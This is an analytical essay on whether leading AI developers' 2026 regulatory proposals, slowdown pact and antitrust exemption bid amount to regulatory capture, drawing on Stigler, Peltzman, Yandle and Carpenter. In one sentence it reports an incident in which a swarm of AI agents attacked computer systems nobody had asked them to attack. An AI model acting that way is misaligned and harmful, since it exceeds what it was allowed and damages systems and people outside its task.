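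Spending on candidates who are sure to win may still be worthwhile if it earns their gratitude. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) describes this as the cryptocurrency industry's strategy and argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its money. Legislators have less reason to fear that money after a string of expensive defeats.

Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those that Public First supported, so the losses don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's side. Bores also lost, but the man who beat him had campaigned on AI safety too, so the spending that defeated Bores did not keep out the position that had made him a target.

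The results do bear on Peltzman's assumption that spending money to persuade the losers reduces their opposition. Here the spending may have increased it, since advertisements paid for by AI companies remind people that AI companies want something. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, the industry would do better to keep quiet, as Wilson expected of industries in client politics. The developers increased their lobbying, which is quieter than advertising, while the advertisements were failing.

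### Membership that keeps changing

The Civil Aeronautics Board protected American airlines from new competitors, and an airline knew who its allies were and what a rule would be worth to it in ten years.

No frontier developer knows whether it will stay among the leaders. TMTPost lists four leaders, and two of them, Anthropic and xAI, did not exist in 2020. xAI has already merged with a rocket company. Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of it, released a competing model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. A developer that might fall behind next year has to consider how a rule would treat followers. A licensing requirement that protects the leaders is worth much less to a company that may soon need a licence to catch up.

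The uncertainty also makes it harder for the companies to hold an agreement together. Frontier developers can see whether the others are contributing, but several believe that whoever leads in the next few years will win a lasting advantage, so they have little reason to be patient.

### Rivals who are hard to keep out

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler and Olson to the technology industry. He argues that laws written for a particular technology concentrate their benefits on established companies and spread their costs widely, so the companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law on fraud, negligence and contracts.

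In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, explores the injustices that captured safety rules could cause, and criticises some proposed remedies. Safety rules are a plausible means of capture because a rule that keeps out dangerous newcomers looks much like one that keeps out all newcomers. But Metcalf does not estimate how likely capture is.

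Thresholds give the argument some support. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold which covers only today's leaders will later cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Suppose a training run just large enough to meet the threshold costs $100 million, and the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. Four years later the same run would cost $24 million. A rule that the biggest companies had accepted for themselves would then also apply to companies a quarter of their size, even if no one had lobbied to change it.

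Whether a rule can keep entrants out depends on who they are. Compliance costs of $50 million may well deter a small American company, but they will not deter Amazon. Licensing also has no effect on models that anyone can already download. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and no law can recall the copies. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, outperformed Ergo on two coding tests.

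Moonshot, like other Chinese developers, answers to another government. It has no voters or donors in the United States, so a politician would lose almost no support by keeping it out of the American market. But it could still sell in most other countries, and it would gain customers there if a licence raised American developers' prices. Export limits on chips help American developers in those countries too, because they slow the training of rival models.

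None of these open-weight models is clearly at the frontier. Followers can take the low-priced end of the market while a few leaders keep the customers who will pay for the best model. An established developer would then gain little from blocking the followers' existing models, but a great deal from making it hard for them to train the next generation.

### What officials know

Ball lists several safety tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and watching for illicit use. Developers also decide what to measure on models they have not released. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but it has relied on companies to give it access.

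*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out how companies use this position. It drew on 17 anonymous interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few Europeans. The interviews covered what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about.

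| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials learn | 9 |
| The industry's prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared dilution, in which capture brings weak rules or none at all. Metcalf's warning is closer to Stigler's account of entry control.

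The study has limits. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through their own contacts, and interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have raised the counts. The counts measure how many experts identified a channel, not how well it works. Leading the Future did not exist until the following year, so the study could not cover the election spending.

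Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws, and the most common justification was the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

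The articles came from four moments when companies were bound to be lobbying, so an average of two and a half instances per article is not surprising. According to the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study, these were the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The list also counts things that the economic theory of regulation would not call capture. A company that breaks copyright law has harmed someone, but it has not got the government to write or apply a rule in its favour. Arguing in public that a rule would slow innovation is ordinary politics unless the argument is false or officials adopt it at the public's expense. The study is a useful guide to where to look for capture, but Birhane and colleagues say that it is descriptive and doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

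A third study examined the written comments that American agencies invite on proposed rules, which a company could in principle use to overwhelm officials with technical material that only it understands. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

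This is good evidence against flooding, but it can't rule out withholding. A developer's most valuable information is what it has learned from its own models, and a comment that leaves this out has fewer citations. The strongest check on withholding may be the rivalry between developers. A company that wants its competitor to face tougher tests has a reason to tell officials what those tests should look for. Employees who speak out also weaken the companies' control over this information.

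### Customers, suppliers and voters

The real opposition includes some of the best-organised businesses in the United States, unlike the users in the invented example. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. Software and services companies accounted for 30 per cent of them. Most of the others worked for industries such as health care, finance, media, manufacturing and defence, where companies buy AI or fear what it will do to them.

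Numbers like these don't show what the lobbyists wanted. A hospital group might oppose both a licence that raised the price of a model and a rule that made hospitals partly liable for the model's errors. It could side with developers on the liability rule, as manufacturers sometimes sided with banks. Still, developers can expect opposition to any rule that raises prices for banks, insurers and arms makers.

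Small companies are organising too. Oprysko (2026) reports in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists to work on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. Suppliers also resist entry control. Nvidia sells to both established developers and newcomers, so it would lose customers if newcomers were kept out. It spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

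Ordinary people are no longer indifferent to AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast in October 2026, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. On the same day, local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

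These numbers overstate how closely the public will watch a rule on testing models. A data centre can raise electricity bills and use water in a particular county, so each voter there may have a lot at stake. Those voters were also asked about it directly on a ballot, but nobody will hold a referendum on how many days a developer must test a model before release. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, so the answers may largely reflect the same local anger.

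Even so, the developers no longer have the public inattention that protected Stigler's industries. Few voters in 1965 had an opinion about trucking licences. When most people already distrust an industry, a journalist or a politician can turn an obscure favour into a scandal much more easily, and politicians know this. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Major AI companies wanted a single federal standard, but Congress dropped the provision at the last minute, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* recounts.

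### Growth against oligopoly

On Stigler's account, a few very rich developers should get more protection than most industries.

The answer is less definite under Peltzman's model, because growth attracts regulation while having few sellers tends to discourage it. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that the few sellers in the invented industry used to illustrate the model always charge a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

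| Units that users buy | Price the sellers charge | Political price | Support gained by changing the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 − p (slump) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.04, by raising it |
| 10 − p (normal) | 4 | 4 | None |
| 19.5 − p (boom) | 6.4 | 4.5 | 0.20, by cutting it |

In Peltzman's model, the politician leaves the industry alone in normal times but has a reason to intervene on the users' side during a boom. For a fast-growing oligopoly, the model can therefore predict rules that limit what the leading companies can charge or keep, contrary to Stigler's prediction.

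Protecting the developers would make political sense again if competition were stronger than the example assumes. If cheap open-weight models held the price at 3 during the boom, the politician would gain 0.32 units of support by raising it to 4.5. Evidence on actual AI prices is mixed. OpenAI's losses suggest that its prices are too low to cover the full cost of research and training, while the tenfold price gap between Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that some customers pay a lot for the best model. The example also treats voters' dislike of high prices as fixed and has the politician set the price directly. In practice, governments only push the price of a model up or down through testing rules, licences and antitrust cases.

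A crash in the AI market would be a better test than the present boom. If demand for AI fell sharply and governments responded by easing antitrust law for the leading developers or keeping foreign models out, Peltzman and Stigler would both have predicted it. If governments did the same while the market was booming and prices were high, only Stigler's version of the theory would fit.

### A verdict on each feature

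The verdicts below are for rules made in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from.

| Feature | For | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Two to four American leaders | Investors and larger technology companies also lobby for the industry | Fits |
| Large stakes | One developer could profitably fund a national campaign alone | The profits are mostly in the future | Fits |
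| Shared interests | Barriers to newcomers would help all the leaders | Developers and their backers fund opposing election groups | Fits poorly |
| Stable membership | Training a frontier model is very expensive | Two of four leaders are under six years old, and Amazon has released a rival model | Does not fit |
| Control over what regulators know | Only developers can see inside unreleased models | Rivals, employees and public testers can inform officials | Fits in part |
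| Entrants who can be kept out | Few companies make advanced chips | Open weights, foreign developers and very rich entrants | Fits only where governments control chips |
| Unorganised opponents | Few people follow technical standards | Business customers, Nvidia, safety groups and angry voters | Fits only for obscure rules |

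## What developers have asked for, and how to read it

George Stigler expected a powerful industry to ask the government for money, protection from newcomers, rules on other industries' products, or help fixing prices. During 2026 the heads of the leading American AI developers published plans for regulating their own companies. Critics soon compared the plans to a barrier against newcomers and to a cartel. The developers replied that they were trying to prevent disasters.

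### The plans of June and July

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating AI in the five weeks to mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the plans have much in common. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single American-led body to set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. The rules would apply only to a small class of the most powerful models. The plans differ on how much power Washington should have.

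In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a federal agency that could block the release of AI models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Every model above a threshold of computing power would have to go through outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these dangers. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

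This is a form of entry control, since a newcomer could not release a powerful model that failed the tests. The number of newcomers kept out would depend on the threshold and on the price and speed of the tests, and the essay gives no figures for these. A company below the threshold would not face the tests. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier.

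Suppose a newcomer spends $1 billion training its first model above the threshold, and $100 million a month on staff and computers (these figures are invented). If the tests cost $50 million and take three months, the fee adds 5 per cent to the cost of training, while the wait costs $300 million. An established developer also has to wait, but it can keep selling its previous model. A deadline for completing the tests would therefore help newcomers more than a discount on the fee.

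Two other requests in Amodei's essay resemble Stigler's favours. The first is for democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, which would slow down Chinese competitors. The second is for drug regulators to prepare to approve AI-assisted medicines faster. Stigler's butter producers wanted the government to encourage bread, and faster drug approvals would similarly increase demand for AI. But Amodei also accepts some costs for AI companies. He suggests that taxes on them could fund income support if AI destroys many jobs, and that they should absorb any rise in electricity prices their data centres cause.

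In September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Obscure technical committees usually write such standards, which should make them easy to influence. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, might have to pass tests that American companies had designed around their own models. American banks wanted something similar from the first Basel accord. Common standards also have a more innocent attraction, because they save money for companies, including newcomers, that can pass one test instead of ten. Amodei gives this as a reason for democracies to make their rules compatible.

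### An agreement to slow down

The proposal that caused the most trouble came in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The proposal has three steps.

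1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

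Developers would continue to train new models under this plan. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

The second step resembles price-fixing, except that the companies would agree on how fast to improve their products rather than on what to charge. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a cartel offers its members much the same thing.

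In a made-up example, two developers have equal shares of the market. Either could spend an extra $2.5 billion a year on training and take customers worth $4 billion in profit from the other. If both spend the money, neither gains customers and each is $2.5 billion poorer, so both would benefit from agreeing not to spend it. American airlines had the same problem when they used up the gains from fixed fares by adding flights. Developers that lose billions on training could gain a lot from a limit on it.

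Now suppose that the two developers care only about preventing a disaster and believe that faster training makes a disaster more likely. Neither can make the world much safer by slowing down alone, because the other would take the lead. They would therefore want the same agreement.

### The antitrust exemption

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint slowdown might break it. Amodei's essay therefore suggested a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Companies can share the results of a dangerous-capability test with very little loss of competition, but agreeing on release dates would reduce it a lot.

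Congress had already considered a narrow antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators including Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by 18 September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that includes xAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs note in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption.

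*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint as built almost entirely from public statements. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and a cartel may be illegal even if its members sincerely fear a disaster.

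The companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for much of what they say they want. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, a developer that insists on a broad exemption probably wants to coordinate on something other than safety testing, most likely the pace of development.

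Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has doubted the companies' sincerity because they want both more safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests can be consistent. A company that wanted everyone to slow down would prefer a law, since a law also binds newcomers, but might settle for a private agreement while Congress debates. The requests fit equally well with wanting to avoid disasters or wanting to spend less on competition.

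### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models.

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use.
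- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Congress had not done so by November, when Amodei was still outlining possible legislation.

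The accord places no burden on newcomers that have not signed it, so it does not act as a barrier to entry, though it may help the signatories avoid a law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. These meetings have the president's approval, but they do not give the signatories immunity from antitrust law.

### How the requests compare with Stigler's favours

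| Proposal | Who would write the rules | Who would be covered | Main cost to a newcomer | Closest favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Altman, July | A single American-led body | The most powerful models | Outside tests before release | Entry control, if the tests are slow or expensive |
| Amodei, June | Congress and a federal agency | Models above a computing threshold | Tests, security and delay | Entry control, plus help for complementary products |
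| Amodei, September | Developers and democratic governments | Frontier developers | Evaluators on site, and a limit on how fast it can catch up | Price-fixing, applied to quality |
| OpenAI, September | International standards bodies under American leadership | Developers in countries that adopt the standards | Adapting to tests based on other companies' models | Entry control |
| Antitrust exemption | Congress, then the companies themselves | Companies that take part in the talks | None directly | Price-fixing, applied to quality |
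| White House accord | The White House and the signatories | Six companies | None | None, though it may ward off a law |

### The charge of capture

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, makes the most detailed case that these requests would lead to capture. Erickson argues that Amodei asks for audits, which favour large companies because the cost is fixed, but that the September essay does not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic a lot. He says an approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and keep startups out. In his account, the agency's advisers would come from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's own investors, and its evaluators would come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He expects the greatest harm to fall on Meta's open-weight models, which he puts about four months behind the best closed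 ones.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

Timothy Carney thinks "capture" is too mild a word, because an industry doesn't need to capture rules it created (Carney 2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*). The economic theory's definition of capture covers this case too, provided the public loses as a result.

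Other critics look at what the companies stand to lose. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing down. Limiting the pace of development could preserve that lead.

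The critics come from more than one political camp. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), who write for the liberal Washington Monthly, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Carney and Doescher write for the conservative Washington Examiner. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic and co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. His warning is more credible than a competitor's would be because he would share in Anthropic's profits from an oligopoly.

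Erickson's points about liability and antitrust are strong, but the one about startups is weaker. A startup whose models fall below the threshold would not need approval, and one that can afford a training run above it can probably afford an audit. Meta can certainly afford an audit. Its real difficulty is that a cautious regulator might refuse to approve any open-weight model, because nobody can recall one after release.

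The argument about donors is also weaker than it looks, because at least one of the investors Erickson names was concerned about existential risk before he invested. Jaan Tallinn helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic was founded.

### What the developers reply

Amodei has written that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. The substantive replies to this accusation are that the rules would spare small companies, that Anthropic took the first step without waiting for its competitors, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

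The claim about lost revenue is hard to check because nobody knows what Anthropic would otherwise have earned. Inviting evaluators into the company is better evidence because outsiders can see whether it happened and the evaluators may find something embarrassing.

But a reputation for safety also has commercial value. In the November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies become more interested in a practice when they lose candidates over it. If that is true, at least some of Anthropic's sacrifices bring benefits that offset them, which makes them weaker evidence of motive. Amodei regards these benefits as a strength of the strategy, since they give selfish competitors a reason to behave well.

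### How a firm can profit from a cost

A company may ask for a rule that costs it money because the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 article by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how the company can profit from this. A firm that undercuts its competitors loses money at once and can only hope to recover it after they leave the market. Raising their costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they produce less or charge more. The firm profits if the price it can charge rises by more than its own cost per unit.

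Take two invented developers that must both pay for the same annual audit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 100 million | 2 million |
| Yearly price | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of the audit | $50 million | $50 million |
| Audit cost per subscription | $0.50 | $25 |

The small developer has to raise its price sharply, accept a loss or close. If this allows the large developer to charge one dollar more without losing customers, it collects an extra $100 million and pays $50 million for the audit. Any price rise above 50 cents leaves it better off.

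If liability for harm from the product instead costs each developer 50 cents per subscription, the large developer again pays $50 million, but the small one pays only $1 million, so neither gains an advantage over the other. This is why Erickson and other critics find it suspicious when a large developer supports audits but says nothing about liability.

The theory applies less if the large developer's main competitor is equally large. Both then pay 50 cents, and neither can raise its price by a dollar without losing customers to the other. An audit rule would do little to help Anthropic compete with OpenAI or Google, but it could help all three if many small developers with cheap models were holding prices down.

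Exempting small developers also changes the result, because they no longer pay for the audit. They then have no reason to raise their prices, and the large developer gains nothing for now. But a small developer that grows past the threshold has to pay the full amount. Amodei's reply about sparing small companies is therefore a good answer to the charge that the rules would ruin them, but it deals less fully with the charge that the rules would stop them from growing.

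### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave moral arguments for a rule a larger role than economists often do. Some American states and towns banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while quoting the Baptists in public, and the groups never had to meet.

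A Sunday ban on alcohol sales may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it, so their support does not make a rule bad. Commercial supporters matter more for the form a rule takes. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, a 1981 book by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes a policy backed by environmental groups that wanted cleaner air and by eastern American mines that wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The policy made new power stations install expensive equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned cleaner western coal. A simple limit on sulphur would have let many of them use western coal without the equipment.

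For AI, the obvious Baptists and bootleggers are safety groups and established developers, respectively. Both might support mandatory testing, but safety groups would care mainly about whether the tests find dangerous models, while developers would also care about who pays, how long approval takes and whether open-weight models can pass. Those details are the best places to look for commercial influence.

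Yandle's Baptists had a moral motive and his bootleggers had a financial one, but the two motives are harder to separate in AI. Some of Anthropic's investors also fund safety groups, and Amodei could hold both motives at once. People more easily believe arguments that benefit them, so even the head of an AI company may not know which motive matters more.

### The opposite suspicion

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies avoid regulation by using technical measures that they present as protecting the public. Some can help a company escape existing law, as when it uses encryption or synthetic data to argue that privacy rules do not apply. Others, including safety evaluations and techniques for controlling a model's behaviour, can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry runs.

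The White House accord fits this account better than it fits Carney's. The companies promised controls and audits, and the president said they should police themselves. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, also helps fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation.

Amodei's plans are harder to explain this way, because someone who wants to avoid regulation would not normally ask for an agency that can block releases. Altman's July plan also included outside tests and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. OpenAI's public statements do not show whether it wants strict rules or supported a strict plan because it expected Washington to reject it.

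Together, the two suspicions can explain almost anything a developer does. Critics can read a request for a strict law as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, and a voluntary promise as an attempt to avoid a law. A critic who can switch between these explanations after the event has not shown that either is true. To test them, the critic has to specify beforehand which requests would count as evidence against them.

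### Why a request rarely reveals its motive

A simple condition shows where the problem lies. Let P be the change in a developer's yearly profit from a rule, and S the rule's net value to the public. Let w be the weight the developer gives to a dollar of public benefit compared with a dollar of its own profit. The developer supports the rule if

P + w × S > 0.

The table compares a purely self-interested developer, whose w is zero, with one whose w is 0.1. The amounts are invented and are in millions of dollars.

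| Rule | P | S | Developer with w = 0 | Developer with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful audits that also hold back rivals | +50 | +2,000 | Supports | Supports |
| Liability for harm | −100 | +3,000 | Opposes | Supports |
| A licence with useless tests that raises prices | +150 | −3,000 | Supports | Opposes |

Both developers support the audits, so an observer can't infer anything about w from their support. The observer can distinguish the developers by their positions on the other two rules, where profit and the public interest conflict.

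Most of what developers asked for in 2026 probably belongs in the first row. Erickson's question about liability is a good one because it belongs in the second. Still, a developer's silence on liability is weak evidence that it is purely self-interested. A developer with a w of 0.01 would value the public benefit at $30 million, less than the $100 million it would lose, so it would oppose liability even though it cared somewhat about safety.

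The 2024 California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed is a rough real-life comparison because it included liability. Amodei recalls having mixed feelings about it, because a law written too early might impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. This objection is reasonable, but it is also convenient for an AI developer. By 2026 all three laboratory heads wanted outside tests. They may have changed their minds because the dangers had become clearer, or because they now had larger leads to protect.

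### Carpenter's standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter proposed a way to handle this uncertainty in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the book on capture that he edited with David Moss. He argues that anyone who alleges capture should show three things.

1. What the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove it wrong.
2. That the policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
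3. That the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

The charge against the developers does not yet meet this standard. Erickson and Carney oppose the proposed rules, but a critic would also have to show which models need testing and how much testing is worth its cost. There is no federal licensing or audit law that could have departed from that benchmark. The administration also rejected the request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360. Critics have, at most, evidence of attempted capture, which is much more common than successful capture.

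The evidence on the third point could soon improve. The consumers' complaint relies on public statements and contains no internal documents. If a judge lets the case proceed, their lawyers could demand emails and minutes that show why the companies wanted to coordinate. A memo about keeping a competitor from catching up would support the charge, while months of worried messages about losing control of a model would weaken it. American lawsuits against tobacco companies produced this kind of evidence.

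Legislators could also change the proposals to learn whether a developer mainly wants safety or protection from competitors. Congress could charge testing fees in proportion to revenue, set a deadline for the testers and let newcomers use a public laboratory free of charge. The tests would be just as strict but would give established developers much less of an advantage. A developer that mainly wanted safety should still support the law, while one that mainly wanted protection would lose interest or lobby to restore the old terms. Adding liability would put a developer's support under more strain, since it would also cost the developer money.

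Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which makes the regulation less useful but still better than nothing. Sacks and Erickson treat the prospect of capture as a reason to reject the developers' plans, but it is a reason only if the capture would be strong. If a testing law would prevent a serious attack and also give Anthropic a small advantage, Congress would do better to remove the advantage and keep the tests.

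## Who gained from the AI rules adopted so far

A finished rule is better evidence of who gained than a developer's request, because researchers can compare it with earlier drafts and see whose terms prevailed. The rule can restrict entry by competitors, be weaker than first proposed, or impose a burden that developers opposed. Stigler thought the last outcome would be rare. Four international efforts have produced texts that can be examined this way: the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, a Council of Europe convention, technical standards, and the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

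### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, included no separate rules for them in its first draft of the AI Act, which regulated particular uses of AI such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, general-purpose models became one of the hardest issues in the negotiations.

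| Stage | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission's draft, April 2021 | None |
| Governments' position, December 2022 | Some of the duties for high-risk uses, with the details left for later |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Risk assessment, testing and registration for every "foundation model", whatever the size of its developer |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
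| Final law, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, plus testing, security and incident reporting for models with "systemic risk" |

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can dispute this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold.

Large American developers wanted lighter obligations. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. Under the final AI Act, they do not. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany also lobbied against strict rules for models, and their governments supported them. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In the Basel negotiations, bank regulators had similarly tended to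 side with the largest bank in their own country.

The final law is weaker than Parliament's text, but small and open developers got most of the relief. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open licence can skip most of the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The law also directs regulators to offer small firms simpler ways to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used for the original.

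This is close to the opposite of entry control, since the biggest developers have the most duties and newcomers the fewest. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to exceed it, and Mistral had none that did. The law therefore raised costs for the leading American developers relative to a European one that trailed them, as one would expect of a government that favours its own producers. But a government that cared only about safety might have drawn the same line, because the largest models were also the most capable, so one can't tell from the threshold alone which motive mattered.

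Compared with the Commission's first draft, the law adds costs for developers, and they did not manage to postpone it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause, but the Commission kept the model rules on schedule. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, to December 2027 in most cases, and extending some of the relief for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees. Businesses that use AI for things like hiring and lending would gain most from this delay. Frontier developers would gain less because their main duties apply to models.

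### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms, and a Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts wrote the Code, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on three drafts. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the planned date given in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025).

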